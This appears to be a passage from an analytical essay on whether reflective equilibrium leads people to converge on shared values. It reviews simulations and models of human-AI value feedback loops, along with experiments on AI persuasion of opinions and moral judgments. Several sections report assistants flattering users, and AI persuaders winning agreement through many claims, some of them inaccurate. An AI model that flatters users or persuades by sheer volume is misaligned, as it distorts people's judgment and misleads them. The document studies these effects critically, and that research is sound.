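It is also unclear whether larger topics produce more ties. Freivogel expects many more, and points out that a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements. In the later simulations, however, the average number of best states didn't grow with the number of sentences. Those simulations covered only small topics, because the computation quickly becomes too demanding.

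### Different starting points

Freivogel compared pairs of starting points. In 2,444 of the pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those (27%) both led to the same one. He calls this respectable for random starting points, but expects that groups of more than two would agree less often.

People can also move closer together without reaching the same end point. Freivogel counts two sets of commitments as compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Reflection made 27% of the initially incompatible pairs compatible, but 17% of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible.

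I think this gain looks larger than it is. A starting set that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other set, so some of the improvement comes from people removing their own contradictions rather than moving toward each other. Freivogel also compared the sets sentence by sentence, which avoids this problem, and found that average similarity rose modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

He then took 30 structures and tried every possible starting point. A person can accept, reject or ignore each of seven sentences, which gives 2,186 starting points if she has at least one commitment. In a typical structure, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria, about 1% of the number of starting points. In this model, reflective equilibrium clearly has fewer end points than starting points, though some critics had suggested it might have as many.

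In all 30 structures, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. Coherence ruled out most combinations of views but no individual view. If one of the sentences were "A family may let a widower believe his companion loves him," some end point would include it and another would include its denial. Critics of coherentism feared that any claim belongs to some coherent system, and this result is close to that.

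This result almost always requires varied starting points. Freivogel found only 8 runs out of 30,879 in which the end points reached from a single starting point included, between them, every sentence and its negation. He also thinks people who reached drastically different equilibria would treat the disagreement as a reason to reflect further. That seems right, and it resembles Scanlon's advice to look for the place where two people's reasoning diverged. But the model doesn't include interaction between people, so the simulations can't show that further reflection would narrow the range. His reply also assumes that someone still holds the views at the other end point and can disagree.

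### Why some people end up closer than others

The weights influence how far people converge, as Freivogel's results for three settings show.

| Weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness | Starting points with only one end point | Pairs that reach the same end point | Compatible pairs, start and finish | Typical number of end points per structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
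| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

People agree most when systematicity has the most weight and least under the weights in the bottom row, which also preserved the judgment about the switch. Freivogel concludes that critics underestimate how much the demand for a systematic theory narrows people's options.

Giving systematicity more weight can also increase the number of best-scoring states, as Freivogel and Cacean found in the original version of the model. One possible reason is that any theory with a single principle gets a perfect score for systematicity, even if it implies almost nothing, so a person who cares mainly about systematicity has many equally good choices.

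If people converge on the same values because they all prefer simple theories, their agreement is evidence for those values only if the right values are simple. Queloz argues that truths about value may not form a system, which is a reason to doubt that the right values are simple.

The outcome also depends on which arguments are available. In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) used a variant of the model to study whether citizens with different moral doctrines would accept the same political conception of justice. They did so in 34.7% of 70,000 runs on average, but the rate was zero when none of the four available doctrines had any logical connection to the conception, and 74.5% when all four implied it. The program fixes these connections in advance, whereas people outside the simulations find new arguments as they reflect, and may increasingly get them from an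 AI assistant.

### Deciding one case at a time

The people in these simulations can mostly survey a whole topic at once. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) instead model people who consider one case after another, as someone does when reading a series of thought experiments.

A string of yes-or-no answers represents each case. A rule has a central case and a tolerance, the share of answers that may differ from the central case. With four questions and a tolerance of 0.25, the rule centred on YYYY covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one answer.

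The person has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, adjust the tolerance or move the central case. She never reverses an earlier verdict. These restrictions ensure that each person eventually sorts every case and reaches her own equilibrium.

Suppose a woman wants a rule for what counts as good care for her father. She asks whether a machine provides the care, whether it comforts him, whether he chose it, and whether it takes up the family's time. Her central case is a machine companion that comforts him, that he chose, and that takes none of the family's time (YYYN). She then considers a welcome visit from his granddaughter (NYYY). Her rule excludes the visit because it differs from the central case in two answers, but she feels sure that it is good care.

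She can include the visit by moving her central case to either NYYN, which could be a paid carer, or YYYY, which could be a companion that his family has to help him use. Each move changes one answer, and by default the model picks between such options at random. Both new rules include the visit and the original companion, but they differ on six of the sixteen possible cases, and only the first includes the paid carer. She and a sister who started with the same rule and the same intuition could disagree from then on, although neither had made a mistake.

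Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten. When members started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Members who started with the same rule diverged less, but they still diverged. The divergence grew with the number of cases they had intuitions about, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to choose differently. Members who mostly adjusted their tolerance stayed closer together than those who mostly moved their central case, because adjusting tolerance gave them fewer options.

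To keep the number of equilibria low, group members needed the same starting rule, the same habits for handling conflicts, the same ranking of features, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases. Even then, they weren't certain to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also made intuitions depend on a key feature, so that, for example, people intuitively accepted a case only if it had that feature. This reduced the spread of equilibria when people had few intuitions but made no difference when they had many.

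They argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should find agreement even harder. I'm less sure that the ban on reversing earlier verdicts favours it. The ban helps each person reach an equilibrium, but it also makes early accidents permanent. The sisters might agree again if they could reconsider the paid carer after seeing more cases. The results are good evidence that small choices can separate people who start together, but weaker evidence about how far apart they would stay.

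### Shared precedent and shared assistants

If agreement is this hard to reach alone, people who do agree have probably influenced one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest precedent as one such influence. Judges try to rule consistently with earlier decisions, and philosophy teachers tell students which verdict on a case most people accept.

A follow-up model from 2024 added precedent to groups of seven. When a member classified a case, she announced her verdict to her neighbours in a network. A neighbour who had not yet decided the case still decided it herself, but she could use the verdict to settle a conflict between her intuition and her rule. If she had no intuition, the verdict could prompt her to change her rule.

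The modellers also built in a correct rule and gave members intuitions that pointed toward it. Whether more connections helped the largest group of agreeing members find that rule depended on how many intuitions there were. When there were intuitions about only three of the 32 cases, connections helped most if every member had all three, though the largest groups that found the rule still averaged fewer than two members. When there were intuitions about all 32 cases and every member had the full set, connections made practically no difference, because the largest group found the rule anyway. They helped more when the modellers scattered only three or four full sets among the seven members. Even a network in which everyone heard everyone else didn't guarantee agreement. Because of precedent, the same group could also have settled on a different rule if its members had considered the cases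 in another order.

Nobody in these simulations consults an AI assistant, so applying the results to assistants is an inference. An assistant that everyone uses might act as a strong form of shared precedent, because it could give millions of people the same verdict on a case before they had thought about it. It could also provide much of what Baumgaertner and Lassiter thought it implausible for people to share, by suggesting the same principle to everyone, mentioning the same features first and raising the same cases in the same order.

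The resulting agreement would not show that the surviving end point was the best one. Where precedent helped the simulated groups find the correct rule, it could do so because the modellers had given them intuitions that pointed to it. Unless there is reason to think people's moral intuitions are similarly reliable, people might agree on any end point their starting judgments allow. An assistant that also learns from its users could reinforce whichever end point they happened to approach first.

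An assistant could also counteract this by telling each person about end points she had not reached and the choices that led other people there. That would give her the kind of disagreement Freivogel relies on, even if everyone around her shared her view.

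## How people and AI can come to rest together

The people in those simulations weigh arguments, but no AI system takes part. Tomašev and colleagues' model of the loop includes an assistant and leaves out arguments. It is too crude to show whether a change of view is reasonable, but it can be used to calculate exactly where the person and the assistant will settle and what determines that point.

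### The equations

For one user and one assistant, the model comes down to two equations:

V′ = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M′ = λ(V − M)

As before, V is the user's values, M is her assistant's picture of them, α is the assistant's influence on her, and λ is how fast it learns from her. V′ and M′ are the rates at which V and M change. The added term represents her own experience. In it, E is the environment, meaning the values that would best suit her circumstances, and w is how fast she learns from it. The full version also includes small random changes. By default, α and λ are 0.1 and w is 0.05.

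One question that divides the island from the valley is whether a companion may tell a lonely old man that it loves him. On a scale where −1 means never and 1 means whenever it comforts him, the widower's daughter starts undecided at 0 and her assistant starts at 1. The assistant's view pulls hers up, her view pulls the assistant's down, and whatever she learns from visiting her father pulls her view toward E.

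### How an assistant slows its user down

Tomašev and colleagues focus mostly on what happens when circumstances change. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing it by v(α + λ)/(λw). At a speed of 0.002 per step, she would trail by 0.04 if the assistant had no influence on her, by 0.08 at the default influence, and by 0.16 if α were 0.3. The assistant trails even further because it learns from a user who is already behind.

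The distance between the user and the assistant, however, is v/λ, which is 0.02 in all three cases. Checking only whether the assistant matched its user would therefore show the same close match whether the user trailed by 0.04 or 0.16. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the total cost to the pair always rises with α, so under steady drift no fixed level of influence avoids it. Assistants that learn faster do less harm because their picture of the user is more up to date.

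Sudden changes have similar effects. In simulations where E jumps by 0.8, people take longer to recover as α rises, and recovery is especially slow when α is above 0.25 and λ is below 0.1. In a smaller experiment where E jumps by 1.5, a population with α at 0.1 recovers quickly, but Tomašev and colleagues describe one with α at 0.5 as trapped.

"Trapped" is probably too strong, because they prove elsewhere that the pair always returns to its steady state if all the weights are positive. With the default learning rates and no random changes, the equations imply that a user closes half the gap in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 steps at α = 0.1, and 80 steps at α = 0.5. The experiment ended 120 steps after the jump, when a strongly influenced user would still have been recovering slowly, with more than a third of the gap left to close.

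### The trust trap

In the model, a user can keep relying on her assistant while both fall behind, which is the trust trap. The chance that she uses it is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between V and M, and γ (5 by default) sets how much that distance puts her off. In the drift example d is 0.02, so she uses the assistant about 99.8% of the time. Because the formula does not include E, this figure stays the same however far behind they both are.

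Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users whatever the facts, makes the trap harder to escape. Tomašev and colleagues represent it with an index s between 0 and 1, and multiply the exponent by 1 − s to reduce the distance the user perceives. If the assistant is actually 0.6 away from the user, she uses it about 17% of the time when s is 0 and about 70% when s is 0.8.

The trap explains why she keeps using the assistant, but in the equations above it doesn't affect how her values change. The modellers hold α constant no matter how often she uses the assistant. They also mention a more general version in which her use of the assistant would change its influence.

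Another extension affects the daughter's values directly. Suppose she learns about her father's life mostly through her assistant's summaries, so that a share φ of what she takes to be her circumstances is really the assistant's picture of her own values. The assistant's influence then rises to α + φw, and her learning from the world falls to w(1 − φ). If φ is 0.9, her lag in the drift example grows from 0.08 to 0.98, about half the length of the scale. As φ approaches 1, her learning from the world approaches zero, leaving her with no outside input.

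### Where the two of them stop

Tomašev and colleagues do not set out the next three cases, which are new working from their equations.

Suppose that E is fixed and w is above zero. The assistant stops changing only when M equals V. The assistant then no longer pulls on the user, who stops changing only when V equals E. Both therefore end at E wherever they began. The assistant affects how long this takes but not the endpoint, which fits the paper's result for people without social ties. If companions did leave old people more isolated, and the daughter could see this for herself, the loop could delay her conclusion but not prevent it.

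Now suppose that w is zero. Multiply the first equation by λ and the second by α, and add them. The right-hand sides cancel, so λV + αM never changes. When V and M meet, they must both be at:

(λV0 + αM0)/(λ + α)

V0 and M0 are their starting points. If the daughter starts at 0 and her assistant at 1, both end at 0.5 when α and λ are 0.1. If α is 0.3 and λ is still 0.1, both end at 0.75. They agree perfectly in both cases, but where they end depends on how strongly the assistant influences her compared with how fast it learns from her, and not on anything about the widower. An assistant that learned very quickly would mostly adopt her view. With λ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, they would end at 0.1.

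The remaining case is the most realistic of the three, because circumstances often depend on what people value. If most islanders accept affectionate companions, care homes may stop arranging evening visits, and a daughter who insists on visiting will find that little fits around her. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by letting institutions follow people at a rate κ. Without any other change in circumstances, this gives E′ = κ(V − E). The quantity V + (α/λ)M + (w/κ)E then never changes, and all three end at:

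(V0 + (α/λ)M0 + (w/κ)E0)/(1 + α/λ + w/κ)

Suppose α and λ are 0.1, w and κ are 0.05, and the daughter and her circumstances both start at 0. If the assistant starts at 1, all three end at 1/3, and if it starts at −1, they end at −1/3. In both cases the daughter learns from experience throughout, and her values end up matching her circumstances exactly. But the loop has changed those circumstances along the way, so their feedback doesn't lead her to the same values in both cases.

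| Circumstances (user and E start at 0) | Influence α | Assistant starts at | All end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, and she learns from them | any | 1 or −1 | 0 |
| She learns nothing from them | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| She learns nothing from them | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| They follow people | 0.1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| They follow people | 0.1 | −1 | −1/3 |

Slow institutions give some protection. An assistant starting at 1 would move everything to only about 0.08 if κ were 0.005 instead of 0.05, but to about 0.48 if κ were 0.5. Slowness is a disadvantage when change is needed, however, and the assistant makes it worse. Tomašev and colleagues add a steady outside drift to the version in which institutions follow people, and find that stronger influence from the assistant slows society as a whole, which they call double stagnation. When κ equals w, their formula gives society half the speed of the outside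 drift without assistant influence, a third at the default influence, and a fifth when α is 0.3.

As a remedy, they propose an assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values are far from E. This works well in their simulation of a sudden change, but they acknowledge that a real assistant would have to estimate the distance from indirect signs. Another problem is that when institutions follow people, the distance is zero at every end point, so the assistant would not reduce its influence there.

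The same thing can happen to groups whose members never meet. Suppose the islanders and the valley people have no contact, but their assistants train on each other's output. In a simulation of two such users, the assistants move toward each other faster than they follow the people they serve. If the people learned nothing from their circumstances, under the equations both societies and both assistants would reach the same view.

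### Lines of end points and separate ones

When w is zero, the daughter and her assistant can stop anywhere on the scale, so their end points form a line. Suppose they have settled at 0.5 when an advertising campaign moves her to 0.7. She and the assistant then pull each other closer, and if they move at equal rates, they settle at 0.6. They agree again, but they don't return to 0.5. If the campaign had moved both of them to 0.7, they would have stayed there.

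The simulations include random changes in people's values. Nothing outside the pair corrects these changes, so they accumulate and the pair drifts along the line. Over the default run of 10,000 steps, the typical displacement would be about 0.05 at the default level of randomness, and about 0.75 at the higher level that Tomašev and colleagues use for their experiments on sudden change. At the higher level, the pair could cross much of the scale together without anyone having offered a reason.

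A learning rate of exactly zero is an extreme assumption, but a very low rate gives nearly the same result for a long time. Suppose w is 0.001 and E is 0, and the daughter starts at 0 and the assistant at 1. After 50 steps, both are near 0.49 and within 0.003 of each other. They would appear settled to anyone who surveyed them then, but they are still moving toward E and take about another 1,400 steps to cover half the remaining distance.

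These equations cannot produce two separate end points with nothing between them. They are linear, meaning that each pull is proportional to a distance, so any mixture of two resting states is also a resting state. For people and AI to have separate end points that they return to after a small push, there must be non-linear feedback, in which the strength or direction of a pull depends on where people already are.

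*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) gives a clear example, though about skills rather than values. Suppose working unaided yields 1 for a fully skilled person but only 0.5 for someone whose skills have faded, while working with AI yields 0.8 when few people do it and 0.6 when everyone does. Nobody in a skilled population gains by switching to AI, since 1 is more than 0.8, and nobody in a population that relies on AI gains by switching back, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. Both states are therefore stable, with a tipping point between them.

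This kind of feedback might also apply to values. People could lose the habit of thinking through hard cases and then find their assistant's answers more convincing than their own. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes how people and models reach a stable state with little diversity when they depend heavily on each other and outside correction is too weak. As they approach this state, the models match human data more closely but become less accurate about the world the data should describe. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) gives conditions under which its model is stable. It predicts several equilibria and lock-in where those conditions fail, but does not map the equilibria.

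The two patterns call for different precautions. When the possible end points form a line, every small pressure has a lasting effect, but an equal pressure the other way can reverse it. When the end points are separate, the effects of small pressures fade, but a large pressure can carry people past the tipping point, and removing that pressure will not bring them back. A society that tests its assistants for sudden lurches and finds none could still be moving steadily along a line.

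### Networks of agents with different preferences

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies a non-linear model. The agents could be language models that different institutions train while watching one another's output. Each agent divides its probability among a fixed list of responses. In every round, it shifts probability toward the responses that do best against some standard of comparison, judged by its own preferences. A penalty for moving away from a reference distribution limits these shifts. The temperature, β, sets the size of the penalty, so agents with a high temperature stay closer to the reference distribution.

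The results depend on where the reference and the standard come from. Suppose each agent keeps its own fixed reference but compares its responses with what the others currently say. Vojnović proves that a resting state, or fixed point, always exists, and that there is only one if every temperature is above 1/2. At those temperatures, a change of size ε in an agent's neighbours moves the agent by at most ε/(2β), where β is the agent's temperature, and this is less than ε. Two runs with different starting points therefore get closer every round and approach the same resting state, which still depends on the agents' fixed references.

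At lower temperatures there can be several fixed points. Vojnović gives an example with two agents and three responses, A, B and C. One agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, while the other has the opposite preferences, and both pay more attention to each other than to themselves. If the first agent settles on A and the second on B, each prefers its own response to the other's, so neither has a reason to switch. The same is true of B and C, and of C and A. At low enough temperatures there is a fixed point close to each of these pairs, and the agents return to it after a small disturbance.

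This example proves that a loop can have separate, self-restoring end points, but they are not joint equilibria, because the two agents never agree. The example depends on their opposed preferences. If agents share preferences and pay equal attention to each other, there is only one fixed point at any temperature.

Agreement is easier when both the reference and the standard come from the other agents. If everyone already gives the same response, nobody has any reason to move, whatever the response is. Most of these joint equilibria are unstable, though there are as many of them as there are responses, which seems to be the alternative coherent systems objection at its strongest. Agents already close to unanimity on a response move toward it if that response beats every other one when each agent's preferences are weighted by its influence, and move away if it loses to any other. So when there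 are no ties, at most one unanimous outcome can attract the agents. A loop may hold in place far fewer values than everyone could consistently agree on.

The winning response may not be the best one. An agent's influence is its share of the network's attention divided by its temperature, so a popular agent with a low temperature, meaning one that pursues its preferences aggressively, can decide the outcome.

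### What outside feedback can and cannot settle

Agents can also take their reference from one another while judging responses by a fixed standard. Vojnović proves that, whatever their starting beliefs, they then all end up giving the response with the highest total reward, with each agent's rewards weighted by its influence. To test this, he trained three copies of a small language model on different qualities that people had rated, such as how helpful a response was. After 25 rounds in two versions of the experiment, the models together favoured the predicted response on 94% and 93% of the prompts where the weighting made a difference.

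But if two responses tie for the highest reward, starting beliefs do matter. In one of his examples, three agents with identical preferences start with log-odds of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 for one tied response over the other. They all end at the average, about 0.17. The fixed standard eliminates a third response, but the agents' starting beliefs determine how they settle between the other two.

The islanders and the valley people may be in this position, if the facts about loneliness favour neither of their views about companions. In the equations, w could be zero on this question even if people learned quickly from their circumstances on most others. Tomašev and colleagues use a single learning rate for all values, but they acknowledge that influences of this kind probably don't apply uniformly. If the rates differ, good feedback about whether companions make old people happier doesn't guarantee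 that anything is correcting people's views on deception.

Developers could end the dependence on starting points by giving assistants values that never change. Tomašev and colleagues model a constitution as a fixed point C that pulls on M. The daughter and her assistant both end at C if she learns nothing from her circumstances. If she does learn from them, she ends between C and E. With C at 1, E at 0, the default rates, and a constitutional pull of 0.1, she stops at 0.5 and her assistant at 0.75, so they come to rest without agreeing. Vojnović similarly finds that when agents share a changing reference but judge by fixed standards, agents that never update can determine where the others end, whatever the others believed at the start. In both models, the loop has a single end point because somebody chose what would stay fixed, so the quality of the end point depends on that choice.

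### Limits of the models

Even in the most reassuring case, where everyone ends at E, the result may not be good, because E is a fit to circumstances, not a moral truth. If a daughter lives under a government that punishes dissent, valuing obedience might suit her circumstances best. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their model does not distinguish healthy adaptation from harmful shifts, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values might protect people from such harmful shifts. Slowness to adapt, which is a disadvantage throughout their results, would then be a benefit.

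They also did not estimate any parameters from data. Nobody knows whether real assistants influence people more or less strongly than people influence them, or whether one step corresponds to a day or a year. Figures such as 0.5 and 0.75 therefore only illustrate how the end point depends on the rates. Whether there is one end point or many is less uncertain, because in the linear equations that depends on whether people learn anything from circumstances outside the loop's control, not on the exact rates. But people don't always respond linearly. They may ignore views too far from their own or react against them, and Tomašev and colleagues note that ignoring distant views could split a population into several lasting clusters. Their simulations also keep the same people throughout, whereas in reality children grow up with the assistants their parents helped to train.

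The most serious limitation for judging progress is that α covers every way an assistant can change someone's mind, so a sound argument and mere repetition would move the daughter from 0 to 0.5 along the same path.

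## Evidence that AI systems and their users change each other's values

The rates of influence in those models are guesses, but researchers have begun to measure some of the underlying effects. Most experiments test one direction of influence at a time. Many measure stated opinions, such as how strongly someone agrees with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and some measure moral judgments about particular cases. Very few test for a change in lasting values, which should still be visible months later, both in what people do and in situations the conversation didn't cover.

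### Opinions about policy

According to Tomašev and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. Researchers later studied conversations instead of writing aids. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, an AI model or a human tried to persuade people of a position on British policy. After talking to an AI, usually for about 15 minutes, people agreed with the position about 13 points more than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Members of the public increased agreement by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, increased it by 8.3.

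The AI models seem to have been more persuasive because they made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the experimenters held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making more false claims. These are only correlations, but they suggest that good information did not determine how far people changed their views.

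Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, which most assistants aren't trying to do when someone asks about a tax reform. They also measured agreement with individual positions, and someone can change her mind about a policy without changing her values, for example because she has learned what it costs.

### Moral judgments

Advice can also reverse a moral judgment. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analysed answers from 1,269 people about whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. Participants first read advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. When ChatGPT recommended pushing the man and gave reasons, 70% of people judged it right, compared with 27% when it gave reasons against. When the advice contained no reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%,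 which were not significantly different.

People who received opposite advice cannot all have moved closer to the right answer, and the reasons apparently made no difference. This supports the premise that something other than better reasons can determine what people conclude. But the experiment took place in May 2023, used one dilemma, and measured the verdict immediately. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI recommendation with reasons influenced moral decisions about as much as social pressure from other people, while one without reasons had less influence. So the effect of reasons may depend on the task, or on what people now expect from an assistant. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterarguments. That study had no comparison group with human counterarguments,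 so the reversals may be due more to the arguments than to the AI.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in people's general approach to moral judgment. They built two assistants from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone, and a week later discussed the same dilemmas with one of the assistants before answering again. A harmful act led to a better overall outcome in half of the dilemmas but not in the other half, and comparing the two halves gives separate scores for how much a person objects to doing harm and how much they care about outcomes.

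Each assistant raised the score that matched its principles and barely changed the other. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the first score and 0.98 on the second, which are large effects for a single session.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change spread to topics the assistants had not raised. After the dilemmas, people rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia and mandatory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based assistant made people more averse to doing harm, which lowered their intention to vote for each policy. They found no such effect from the assistant that reasoned from consequences, perhaps because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy will do. These estimates come from a statistical model of how one change led to the other, so they are weaker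 evidence than the direct effect on the dilemmas.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI model. Half of them used a version that tended to endorse whatever they had done. Compared with the others, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. This version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 commercial models 2,000 stories in which Reddit users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of them.

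### How long the changes last

Few experiments include a later follow-up with participants. The table shows the results of four that do, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study, and a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories in conversation.

| Study | What it measured | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up |
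|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | Taken as 100% | 36% to 42% after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy opinions, after talking to an AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy opinions, after talking to a human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity, after talking to an AI | 21.3 points | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |
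| Lyu and colleagues | Aversion to doing harm | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Concern for outcomes | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in conspiracy theories | 20% lower | Still present after two months |

People's policy opinions returned most of the way to where they had been. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest model of the loop, in which people learn nothing from their circumstances and a woman whose assistant goes silent keeps the views it left her with. Something else was influencing people, perhaps friends, the news or habits of thought. That is reassuring as long as those other influences stay independent of the assistants. But these people mostly had one conversation about an issue, whereas someone with an assistant on her phone may return to the subject every week. Hackenburg and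 colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

The moral effects look more durable, but the follow-up came after only two weeks. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments, which seems premature. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may partly have remembered their earlier answers, and new dilemmas would have been a better test.

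Evidence that AI changes people's values lastingly is weaker still. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reported a shift in value priorities, but it was temporary. Behaviour can also reveal values, and people whom an AI had persuaded to give to charity were giving no more than anyone else a few months later. So far, researchers have shown that AI can change opinions for months and moral judgments for weeks, but they have not shown that it changes anyone's values permanently.

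### Changes that look like learning

Some of these shifts were probably improvements. Costello and colleagues' participants held false beliefs and became less confident in them after an AI presented evidence. If a later model learned from those people's new opinions, the loop would pass on a correction. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so AI persuasion is not safe in itself.

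Most political and moral questions have no list of correct answers to check against, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, argues in small groups and questions competing experts, and organizers record their opinions before and after. For the study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six commercial models, either about 65 proposals from four earlier polls or about travel. The models were not instructed to persuade, but about 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

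Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. This association was significant for both sets of questions but absent among people who had talked about travel. This counts against treating every shift as joint drift, since the citizens in the polls had listened to each other and to experts, not to chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar changes can have different causes. A model might shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation because it gives people the same reasons, or because it steers them toward views that educated people already favour.

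The deliberative polls narrowed the average gap between Republicans and Democrats by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the AI conversations did not measurably change it. People in a deliberative poll have to answer someone who disagrees with them, and the lack of this in a private conversation with an assistant may explain the difference.

### Whether different assistants lead to different places

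The possibility that people could settle on different coherent value systems matters more if their choice of assistant can determine which one they move toward. Studies by Krügel and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues show that this choice can have such an effect, at least for a while, when the assistants give opposite advice or reason from opposite principles. But the researchers built or selected those differences, and commercial assistants may be much more alike.

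Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from six companies and found no significant overall difference in how the models changed people's views on any of the 12 topics, after adjusting for the number of comparisons. A longer study might still find differences, but this result makes it less likely that users of rival products will drift apart into separate coherent systems. All the products could instead move everyone in the same direction. A comparison between products could not detect that, and users would have no group with different values to compare themselves with.

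An AI assistant's settings may matter more than its brand. In the simulated discussions in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral drew like-minded groups back from extreme views, and a model that knew its users' profiles had the strongest influence. The same assistant could therefore influence two people in quite different ways.

### Whether models take up their users' views

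Users' influence on AI systems is easiest to see within one conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated a chatbot that took a position, and the others read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely shifted, but the chatbot's position moved substantially toward that of the person debating it. Both shifted more when the chatbot had information about the person.

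The null result for people looks inconsistent with the 13-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found. This may be because their models were instructed to persuade and made many claims, whereas Jiang and colleagues' chatbot tended to give way. Jiang and colleagues' sample was also small enough to miss a shift of a few points.

In the terms of the earlier model, the chatbot learned from the user faster than it influenced her, so the two would end up close to her starting view. This is a problem for a person who wanted her view tested, because she got her own view back. Giving way in a conversation also doesn't make a lasting change to the chatbot's values. Unless it has a memory, it will start the next conversation where it started this one.

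Lasting change in a model requires training, and Cheng and colleagues show why training might carry users' preferences into models. People rated the flattering version's answers about 9% higher in quality than the other version's, trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on such ratings will tend to reward flattery. This is a strong reason to expect the effect, but Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings and measure how its moral advice changed.

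### Experiments on the whole loop

In 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested nearly the whole feedback loop between AI systems and their users. They found that AI systems trained on people's slightly biased judgments exaggerated the bias, and that people who then worked with those systems became more biased themselves. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* objects that laboratory evidence of this kind relies on artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, that are very different from moral reflection.

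Later experiments with mixed groups of people and AI models have had more encouraging results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised one another's stories, while groups that included people kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions become less polarized in mixed networks. However, less polarization can itself be a loss of diversity, so these findings do not all show that mixed groups preserve diversity.

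*The Lock-in Hypothesis* tries to model the loop at a larger scale. Its simulation has 100 agents, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent holds an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum and consults an authority it takes to be an expert. The authority is the same language model, and it only summarizes what the agents currently believe. On Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the agents began divided between two camps, and after 200 rounds almost all held nearly the same view. On all four topics, they converged near one end of the opinion scale.

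This shows how a population could become confident in its views by consulting an authority that reflects those views. It doesn't show how likely that is, because the agents are instructed to trust the authority and receive no new evidence. The outcome may also depend on the wording of the instructions. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), networks of language models converged more when prompted for the group's likely consensus than when prompted for their own opinions.

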